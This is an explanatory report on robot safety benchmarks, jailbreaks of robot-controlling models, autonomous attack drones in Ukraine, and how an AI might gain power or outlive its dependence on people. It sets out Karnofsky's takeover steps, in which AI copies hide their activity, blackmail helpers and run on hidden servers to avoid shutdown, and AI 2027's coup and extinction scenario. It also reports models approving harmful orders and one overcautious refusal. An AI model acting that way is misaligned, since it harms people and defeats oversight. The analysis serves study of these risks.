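### Testing whether a model recognises danger

A robot can also hurt someone without pressing hard, for example by serving peanuts to a person with an allergy. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether AI models recognise such dangers. For some questions, an AI model edited ordinary pictures of homes and offices to add a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot, and wrote instructions that would be safe or unsafe in that scene. Other questions came from hospital reports of real injuries. The tested model decided whether each instruction was undesirable, and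 the researchers compared its answers with human judgements.

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 87.7% when the researchers added the best of their "constitutions", or lists of written rules, to its prompt. The rules made a bigger difference when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey any rules in the prompt. Agreement was then 33.6% without rules and 80.9% with them. Part of this difference comes from the wording, because without rules the model had to judge what was desirable, while with them it only had to say whether an instruction broke a rule.

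Specific rules worked better than general ones in this reversed test. A rule like "do not exit the fenced area" means the same thing to a model with bad values as to one with good values. But the best list of rules was about 300,000 characters long, which would slow a robot down. Rules can also make a model too cautious. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because it considered the banana fragile.

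A newer version, ASIMOV-2.0, adds video and the limits of particular robots, such as how much force an arm may use. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) found that models performed differently on text than on images and video, and that small models and models given less time to compute typically did worse. This is a problem for robots, which often have to interpret camera images quickly. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together.

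In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that reasons about scenes and can direct other robot software. *Gemini Robotics ER 2 explained* describes a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether such a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person when an order is unclear. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and responding to people nearby. These tests are more useful than asking a model for its opinion, because they come closer to measuring what the robot will do.

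### Why a refusal in text may not stop the arm

Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested how language models make decisions for robots in a 2025 study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They described everyday situations, such as helping an older person at home, and asked the models to judge or plan tasks, including harmful ones. Every model approved at least one order that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly accepted an order to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane, and several considered it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife.

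The study used text instead of physical robots, and its models are now several generations old. Newer ones would probably refuse more of these orders. But a model that refuses in a conversation might still let a robot do harm, for several reasons.

Whether an instruction is dangerous often depends on the scene rather than the wording. "Place this under the blade" is harmless if "this" is paper but would injure someone if it is a finger. A harmful task can also consist of steps that are harmless on their own. A policy that receives only "pick up the cane" and then "put it in the cupboard" has no information showing that the owner can't walk without the cane.

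Training is another reason. Developers train chat models on examples of refusing, but if a robot's demonstrations contain no refusals, its policy has nothing to imitate when it should refuse. Starting from a vision-language model that learned to refuse in words doesn't solve this, because the part that outputs movements learned from different examples. In a hybrid, anyone who can send instructions straight to the policy can bypass the general model's refusals.

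With the right wording, people can also get a model to follow harmful orders it would otherwise refuse. Sermanet and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers got models controlling three kinds of robot to produce harmful actions, with a 100% success rate. Sermanet's team tested a defence on seven driving situations from that research, using a second model to check each command before the vehicle carried it out. With suitable prompts or rules, the second model caught all seven. This is encouraging, but seven out of seven is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 65%. The team also assumed that nobody had attacked the second model.

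### The flaws in Unitree's robots

An intruder can take over a robot through a security flaw without having to get a harmful order past an AI model. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in several Unitree robots, including the Go2, G1 and H1, which many laboratories use. An attacker nearby could have taken complete control of a robot and used it to attack other robots within range. The attacker would also have had access to the robot's cameras and microphones, and could have used them to spy on a home or office even while the robot stood still.

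The researchers said they contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July. After they published their findings, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would release the updates gradually. The researchers showed what an attacker could have done, but they did not show that anyone had been hurt.

Security gets less attention than collisions in research on humanoid robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety. The EU's Machinery Regulation should help, because it requires control systems to withstand foreseeable attacks and machines to record changes to their software.

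### What changes when software has a body

Robots can cause injuries that nobody can undo, such as a crushed hand. Software harm is more often reversible, since a company can often restore deleted files from a backup, but some of it is permanent too, such as the publication of someone's medical records. Robots also endanger people who never chose to use them. A child visiting a home with a robot, for example, can't consent to the risks that the robot's owner accepted.

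As with Waymo's cars, one software fault can affect a whole fleet. Suppose a fault causes an injury once every 100,000 hours of operation on average. Agility's robots would have a 52% chance of injuring no one in their first 65,000 hours, and if no one was injured, the company might reasonably think they were safe. With 10,000 robots running around the clock, the same fault would injure someone every ten hours on average. An attacker could cause more harm by making many robots act at the same moment.

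Physical limits work in the other direction. A robot can reach only the people near it, its battery runs down, and someone strong enough can sometimes push it over or leave the room. Malicious software can spread around the world in hours without needing a body in every place. The number of robots and their locations therefore matter as much as how capable each one is. (Attack drones are different, because harming people is their purpose.)

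### Safeguards that don't trust the model

Gemini's robot models can stop work when a person enters their area, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Engineers rate a safety function by how often it fails dangerously, and a level commonly required for industrial robots allows less than one such failure per million hours. Showing this by observation alone would take about three million hours without a failure. Engineers instead use simple, duplicated circuits and parts with known failure rates, but they can't do this with a model that has billions of parameters.

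| Safeguard | What it limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Light arms, weak motors and padding | Energy of an impact | Hot, sharp or poisonous objects |
| Speed and force limits in a separate controller | Movements the policy requests | Injuries from a fall |
| Certified sensor that stops the robot near people | Collisions | People outside the sensor's view |
| Emergency stop button | Movement after someone presses it | Harm that happens too fast to react |
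| Fence or fixed work area | Contact with bystanders | Workers who enter for maintenance |
| Software that runs only with the maker's digital signature | Programs from intruders | Flaws in the maker's own software |

These safeguards work only if neither the model nor anyone who hijacks it can change them. If the same computer runs the policy and stores the speed limit, an intruder with complete control of it can remove the limit. The Machinery Regulation prohibits changes to safety settings that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning.

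Physical limits prevent crushed fingers much better than they stop a robot from carrying out harmful orders. A robot can take away someone's cane slowly, with a few newtons of force, and stay within every limit in ISO/TS 15066. Owners can reduce that risk by restricting which tasks a robot may do and who may give it orders, but a robot allowed to tidy a bedroom will usually be able to pick up a cane.

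## Self-steering attack drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both use attack drones in huge numbers, and safeguards like speed limits and emergency stops don't apply to them. Some of these drones now steer themselves for the last part of the flight. The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive charge. Its pilot wears a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera.

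*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). By either count, remotely controlled machines now carry out most strikes, but far fewer of them choose or follow a target without a pilot.

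### What the software does and what people decide

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes in general terms how software and people share the work:

1. The software compares the ground below with a stored map to work out the drone's position without satellite signals, which the enemy often jams.
2. A neural network marks vehicles and soldiers in the video.
3. A person chooses the target and decides whether to attack.
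4. The software locks onto the target and steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

The fourth step changes what human control means. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, drew on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officers and manufacturers and found that the software recognised targets in combat from about a kilometre away on average. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 36 seconds. During that time a soldier could surrender or a civilian car could pull up beside the target, and without a radio link nobody could call off the attack.

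Companies can train their models on the ministry's collection of 5 million labelled battlefield images. The system trained on this collection detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in video streams. That figure doesn't measure how often the system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

### From one hit in seven to three in four

According to the CSIS interviews, self-steering raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. If each drone hits with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p drones per hit on average. The table uses the middle of each range. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, puts the price of an FPV drone at $300 to $400. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that one company's guidance module costs $50 to $100.

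| | Pilot steers throughout | Software steers the last stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 15% | 75% |
| Drones per hit | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Cost per drone | $350 | $425 |
| Cost per hit | about $2,330 | about $570 |

The hit rates are estimates from people who use or sell the technology, not results of a controlled trial. CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times more successful strikes, while the midpoints of the hit-rate ranges give a factor of five. Even the smaller improvement would easily justify the module's cost.

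The number of drones with this guidance is much less clear. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, about 0.5% of that total. By August 2026 its forces were using more than 70 AI systems to strike targets, and over 200 companies were making AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such software, but it does not give the current share.

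Armies can also avoid jamming by using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without a radio signal. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. The pilot can watch the target until impact, so jamming alone doesn't force an army to let software steer. But the cable limits where the drone can fly, and every drone still needs a skilled pilot.

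### Millions of drones a year

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives these figures for Ukraine's production of military drones:

| Year | Drones |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million |
| 2025 | at least 4 million |
| 2026 (planned) | 7 million |

The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to the same report. Officials later raised the Ukrainian figure for 2026 to 10 million, TechRadar reports. Ukraine's General Staff says Russia plans to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026 (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026).

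The totals include reconnaissance drones as well as FPV drones. For 2025, the Polish research institute OSW (2025) projected over 2 million FPV drones, while Just Security puts the number at about 3 million. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, which Ukraine says it confirmed on video. That is about one strike for every five drones built, which fits the low hit rates of drones that pilots steer by hand. The comparison is only rough, because bomber drones can strike more than once.

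Humanoids are nowhere near such numbers, and price is only part of the reason. An FPV drone can fail most of the time and still be worth sending, because each failure costs a few hundred dollars and the army can send another. Figure's humanoid finished 56% of its household chores, which is far too low for a product. A drone also doesn't have to be safe to stand next to, and it does a single short job and touches nothing until the end, so its designers avoid the problems of grip, force and soft objects that make robot hands difficult.

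Ground robots are harder to automate because they have to get past mud, rubble and ditches. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, all steered remotely by people, and no infantry. Ukraine has since captured a Russian position with only ground robots and drones, using seven robotic systems, according to The Decoder. Both operations kept Ukrainian soldiers out of the line of fire but still needed human operators.

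### The "Terminator" test

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes a test two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told the magazine that the drones had no connection to an operator, not even for video. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, puts the number of drones at ten. People who later flew other drones over the area found that the test drones had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

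Kokhanovskyy's account is the only public evidence that this happened. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. A test on this scale is technically plausible because attacking everything in an area is much easier than choosing the right target.

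Whether autonomous weapons are already in regular use depends partly on the definition. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons as those that, once switched on, can pick and attack targets without further human input. A drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen doesn't meet this definition, but the drones Kokhanovskyy described would. *Defining Autonomy* is inconsistent about Russia. It states that no one has fielded a drone that does everything from navigation to attack by itself, though Russia's V2U comes closest. Later, it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

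CSIS wants the definition to include software that picks targets and assigns drones to them, even if the drones are simple. This makes sense, because a pilot who attacks whatever appears on a list may have little more influence on the choice of target than the drone does. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also considers the lack of an agreed definition a critical gap.

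### The dispute over human control

Ukraine wants self-steering drones partly because Russia has many more soldiers, and the Ukrainian military wants to take its own out of direct combat. A typical drone strike also needs three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander who decides on the attack. New operators can learn to use self-steering drones in 30 minutes to a day. Supporters also argue that tired and frightened people make mistakes, and that Russia will keep developing such weapons whatever its opponents do.

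The main legal objection is that these drones might attack people the law protects. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and it forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A drone can't meet these requirements just by recognising uniforms, because surrendering and wounded soldiers wear them too.

The risk to civilians also depends on where an army uses the weapon. Suppose the software marks 90% of soldiers and 2% of civilians as targets. On a stretch of the front with 95 soldiers and 5 civilians, it would mark about 86 soldiers and 0.1 civilians on average. In a town with 5 soldiers and 95 civilians, it would mark an average of 4.5 soldiers and 1.9 civilians, so about 30% of its targets would be civilians. Good results at the front therefore don't show that the same weapon is acceptable in a town.

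Another problem is deciding who is responsible if a drone chooses its own target and kills a family. The commander can blame the software, and the programmer can blame the commander for using the drone there.

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media. But the ministry also promotes drones that complete the attack after losing contact with the operator. These drones can comply with the rule only if the person verifies the target before the link fails, which may be well before impact.

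Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that a human check achieves much. He told UNITED24 Media that operators are under constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI, and that they gain nothing by overruling it, even when they are right. Critics at a hearing in Washington made a related point about speed (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These objections are strong when the check consists of approving suggestions every few seconds, but weaker when a commander has several minutes and other sources of information. They could therefore equally support a rule that slows the process down.

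Drones that shoot down other drones raise fewer objections because their targets have nobody on board. Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 of these interceptors a day by early 2026. In February, interceptors accounted for 70% of the Shahed attack drones brought down in the Kyiv region, according to Just Security.

### Rules in Geneva, a new command in Washington

On 21 November 2026, a UN-backed conference in Geneva agreed to work out rules for autonomous weapons by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

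The conference belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its decisions require consensus, so any one of those countries can block a treaty. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The countries now have a deadline for a text, but Ukraine's drone production will have more than tripled by then if it keeps growing as it has since 2023.

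The United States, which also resisted binding rules, is reorganising its military around these weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the country's 12th combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct US forces (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Congress must approve a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no law passes.

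The command's mission is to build and use cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Most of those could still have human pilots, so the command's name implies more autonomy than its mission requires. But the funding suggests greater ambitions: the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion.

US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Defense Department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year.

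### Fewer people who can refuse

Anyone who wants to use force on a large scale has always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse an order to fire on civilians. Self-steering drones have weakened this check on force but not removed it. At three to six people per strike, 1,000 simultaneous drone strikes take 3,000 to 6,000 people. If software did the flying and the targeting, and one person could supervise 100 drones, ten people could direct the same attack. It would be much easier for a leader to pick ten loyal people than 3,000. Others would still have to transport, arm and launch the drones, and as of March 2025 Ukraine had run only small experiments with drones that coordinate among themselves.

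Automation could also make conflicts escalate faster. A War Room (2025) essay from the US Army War College quotes Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, warning of an uncontrollable arms race. During fighting, if both sides' software answered an attack in ten seconds, a false alarm could lead to 30 rounds of strikes in the five minutes it might take two commanders to speak. With small drones the damage might stay local, but the same speed would be far more dangerous in software that directs missiles. However, a government that has lost only machines may face less pressure to retaliate than one that has lost soldiers.

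Cheap drones are also easy to misuse. A criminal group that stole a few dozen self-steering drones would not need skilled pilots. An intruder could do more damage by breaking into the software that connects a whole force. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and a system called Delta combines their video and other data into a shared picture of the battlefield. Someone who broke into such a system could insert false targets. If future versions also choose the targets and give the orders, any general, hacker or AI system that controls the software will control the drones.

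CSIS argues that the US military should own its version, because such an important system shouldn't depend on the decisions of a company's chief executive. Military ownership would protect the government from that dependence, but it wouldn't protect citizens if the government turned the drones on them.

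## Whether an AI would need robots to do great harm

Even a self-steering drone needs people to build it, arm it and carry it to the front. An AI system that turned against humanity would also need people, at least today, to run the power stations and repair the data centres. Researchers disagree about how much this dependence protects humanity. The answer depends largely on an AI's physical reach, meaning what it can make happen in the material world, through robots or by other means.

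### An AI with only an internet connection

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could be dangerous without bodies. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Karnofsky leaves aside why AI systems would want to do this, and assumes that they would cooperate with one another against people and that each could do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do.

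The argument begins with a calculation. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a company that had trained such an AI could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The company could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 6% of the world's working-age population. Both inputs are rough guesses about a model of around 2036, but even a tenth as many copies would outnumber the staff of any company. Karnofsky then describes how they could gain power:

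1. The copies find security flaws in the company's servers and hide what they are doing. They also earn money, for example by trading.
2. They recruit human helpers with promises, deception or blackmail.
3. The helpers rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the copies have places to run where nobody else can easily switch them off.
4. From there, the copies develop weapons, break into other computer systems and set up factories.

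The third step is Karnofsky's answer to the objection that people could unplug the computers. Unplugging would work best early on, while the AI ran in a few known data centres. It would be much harder once copies were working throughout the economy and some had hidden servers.

The weakest assumption is that the copies all cooperate. If many of them sided with their users instead, people would have defenders as numerous and skilled as the attackers. The copies would also have to keep their plans secret from everyone they hadn't recruited, possibly for years.

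In the later steps, the copies steer military equipment remotely and use robots to manufacture more of it. So Karnofsky is claiming that an AI doesn't need robots at the start, because it can use money and human helpers to get them later.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

An AI can already direct physical work without having a body. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an experiment with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose automated laboratory people can run remotely through software. The aim was to find a cheaper way to make proteins in a mixture of cell machinery and chemicals, without growing living cells.

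GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, and a program checked that the laboratory's machines could make them. The machines then moved the liquids, kept the samples at the right temperature and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next batch. In six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures.

The cost of the protein fell by 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram according to SynBioBeta. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that each litre also yielded 27% more protein. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant scientific papers, it beat the previous record within three rounds, or two months.

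This is good evidence that a model can direct thousands of experiments without controlling any motors itself, but weaker evidence that an AI could do so against people's wishes. Ginkgo and OpenAI set up the connection, people handled the reagents and helped to improve the procedures, and all the experiments used one standard test protein. OpenAI acknowledges that the results may have implications for biosecurity, since a model that can improve a useful procedure might also improve a dangerous one.

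The laboratory was also full of robots, so the case shows only that an AI can use machines that belong to someone else, not that it can manage without them. The owner of the machines can check who is placing an order and what it is for, and can intervene before any machine starts work. However, checking that an experiment is safe is harder than checking that the machines can carry it out, especially if a customer splits a dangerous project among several laboratories.

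### Who would keep the data centres running?

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because power stations would fail and nobody would replace broken chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, debate when this will change. Cotra calls an AI self-sufficient if it could keep increasing its own numbers even if every human died. Such an AI would need machines to mine raw materials, make chips, run power stations and repair one another.

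Cotra thinks an AI would probably need to be self-sufficient to carry out human extinction. Until it is self-sufficient, an AI that wants to keep running has a reason to keep people alive, and capable robots would remove that reason. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* applies the same reasoning to a scenario in which a hostile AI could move against people as early as 2030, "after it's automated enough of the economy to survive without us".

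Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Fifty million would be only 0.6% of the world's population, so an AI that needed that many would have no direct reason to spare everyone else. But those workers depend on other people for food, medicine and transport. Lee adds that the work is scattered around the world, from mines in Chile to telephone poles that someone has to climb, so an AI couldn't keep a small workforce in one place and do without the rest.

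Cotra and Karnofsky can both be right, because Cotra's claim is about extinction, while Karnofsky's "defeat" includes enslavement, which would leave people alive to repair power lines. Lee accepts that, at least a decade before robots could replace people, an AI could in theory run a society by directing them through cameras and earpieces, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

The main question is therefore whether enough people would keep working for an AI that had turned against them. If they would refuse, the AI's dependence on human labour protects people from losing control as well as from extinction. If they would work for pay, out of fear, or because they didn't know who was giving the orders, it may protect them only from extinction. Occupying armies have often kept factories and railways running with workers who hated them, but those armies had soldiers to enforce their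 orders. An AI without robots would need human enforcers or control of armed machines.

Dependence also restrains only an AI that wants to keep running and understands what it needs, so it would not restrain an AI that misjudged its situation or a person who used an AI to develop a weapon. For those dangers, laboratory checks and computer security matter more than the number of robots.

### AI 2027 and the robot economy

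*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes how an AI might escape its dependence on people. It has two endings. In the one where the United States and China keep racing, events go like this:

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2027 | A superhuman AI advises the US government. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off. |
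| 2028 | Both countries set up special economic zones. The AI directs human builders through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and by December the zones produce a million robots a month. |
| 2029 | The zones spread around the world, and most people no longer do useful work. |
| 2030 | The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill most of the survivors. |

In this scenario, the AI gains political influence through advice and lobbying before it has many robots, and biological weapons kill most people. The robots matter mainly because they run the economy afterwards. The scenario therefore combines Karnofsky's view of how an AI could gain power with Cotra's view of what it would need before it could do without people.

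Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the economy inside the zones would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it could trade with people. One of their reasons is that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This comparison leaves out the steelworks, chip plants and power stations that a car factory depends on, which would have to double too. They also cite, and basically agree with, a report on the "industrial explosion" by the research organisation Forethought.

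Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the scenario and its dates show roughly what they considered the single most likely course of events, not the team's average forecast. The team's median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

### Why an automated economy could double in a year

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) supports a similar doubling time with better data. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder used them to calculate that if machines did all the work and producers reinvested everything they made, the economy could double roughly every year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays.

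A much simpler model shows why the growth rate could be so high. Let y be the value that $1 of machinery produces in a year after paying for materials, s the share of this that owners reinvest, and δ the share of machinery that wears out. The growth rate is

g = s·y − δ

Suppose $100 of machinery produces $80 a year, and $10 of the machinery wears out each year. If owners reinvest everything, the stock of machinery grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. If they reinvest only a fifth, as people roughly do today, it grows by 6% a year and takes almost 12 years to double. Reinvesting more would make little sense today because there would be nobody to operate the extra machines, a limit that robots would remove.

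Binder's estimate is conservative in some ways, because it assumes no new inventions and uses production methods from 2017. But it also assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could operate robots well enough to do the physical jobs. Models still lack the skill for many physical tasks, as their failures with plugs and bowls show. The first doublings would also be slower. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

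Suppose people still had to do one task in 20. Binder points out that workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. This is a good reply to the idea that a few hard-to-automate jobs would prevent rapid growth. But production would still depend on people throughout that growth, so an industrial explosion could begin long before an AI could survive without them.

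Human rulers also depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, who might refuse an order. Binder warns that full automation could make every state like one that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its people. A leader with a robot economy could do enormous harm even if the AI obeyed every order.

### From 50,000 humanoids to a billion

Current production is tiny by comparison. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year and forecasts over 50,000 for the full year. That forecast looks safe, because DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the total to over 38,000.

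These counts are uncertain, partly because companies define humanoids differently, and some of the robots have wheels. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also gives another research firm's estimate of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone.

AGIBOT shipped about 9,700 humanoids in those six months and Unitree over 7,000. UBTECH, another Chinese company, shipped around 1,000. It has raised its 2026 target for its Walker S series to 5,000, so it would have to ship about four times as many in the second half of the year. US companies ship far fewer. Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to research that Fortune (2026) cites.

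To get from 50,000 humanoids a year to a billion, production would have to double about 14 times:

log₂(1,000,000,000 / 50,000) = log₂(20,000) ≈ 14.3

How long this takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time. The table compares several rates. The past trends come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), and the forecast of over 510,000 humanoids in 2030 comes from the market researcher IDC (2026).

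| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Years to reach a billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Hypothetical | 3.6 |
| 6 months | Humanoids, 2022–2025 | 7 |
| 1 year | Binder's automated economy | 14 |
| 14 months | IDC's forecast, starting from 50,000 in 2026 | 17 |
| 8 years | Robotic arms, 2022–2025 | 117 |

An AI might not need a billion robots to do without people. If 50 million robots could replace the tens of millions of workers who are necessary today, annual production would reach 50 million after ten doublings. At one doubling every six months, this would take five years. But Denain and Rivière consider the recent trend a poor guide, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity.

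*AI 2027* requires much faster growth. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, and reaching that rate by the end of 2028 would take nearly eight doublings from 2026 production, or one about every four months. However, the scenario includes robots of many kinds, and the world already makes 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners. A million a month would therefore be remarkable for machines that can build factories, but not for robots in general.

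Wars provide the best examples of rapid increases in production. Denain and Rivière report that US production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold per year during the Second World War, and production of synthetic rubber grew 4.65-fold. Production that doubled every quarter would grow 16-fold per year, over three times as fast as synthetic rubber production did, and would have to sustain that rate until output reached a billion.

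### Gears, factories and hands

The scarcest parts of a humanoid are its reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint. They convert the fast, weak spin of a small motor into slower, stronger rotation. Factories worldwide make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six each. The table shows the limits Denain and Rivière calculate for several parts, assuming humanoids get the entire present supply.

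| Part | Humanoids a year | Doublings above 2026 production |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 3.3 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 4.3 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 4.6 |
| Roller screws | 1,500,000 | 4.9 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 6.5 |

These limits will rise as suppliers expand. Making reducers doesn't require clean rooms like those for computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Motors also usually need rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China, so a trade dispute could delay production in other countries even if the world had enough magnets.

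Batteries are much less of a problem. The world makes batteries with a total capacity of about 2 billion kilowatt-hours each year. If a humanoid needs 2 kilowatt-hours, 10 million robots would take 1% of a year's supply, though a billion would take all of it. Raw materials probably wouldn't run out. A billion robots as heavy as Figure 03 would weigh 61 million tonnes, less than half as much as 90 million cars of 1.5 tonnes each.

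Robot hands could make the shortage of reducers worse. Tesla's latest Optimus design has about 50 actuators in each hand. If other companies build similar hands, each robot could need three times as many reducers, including tiny ones that existing suppliers may struggle to make in such numbers. Simple grippers avoid this problem and can already do many jobs. Lee suggests people could redesign machines with bigger knobs to suit clumsy robots.

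New factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and at least two years in most Western countries. If building takes nine months, a company that wanted to double production every quarter would always need enough factories under construction to make seven times its current output. To double every year, it would need only enough to make about 0.7 times its current output. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories as big as Tesla's in Texas, and producing a billion a year at the same density would take 2,000.

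Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They conclude that the world could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume ordinary people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots, so a superintelligent AI might increase production faster. But it would still have to wait for concrete to set and for suppliers to install machines.

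### Customers and repairs

Companies will build these factories only if they expect customers. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and data collection, according to Counterpoint Research. Manufacturing and warehousing together accounted for 18%, or about 4,000 robots.

If a humanoid could replace workers, finding customers would be easy. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it did only 40 hours' worth of work a week, it would take 25 weeks, not counting electricity and repairs. Price is therefore a smaller obstacle than skill and reliability.

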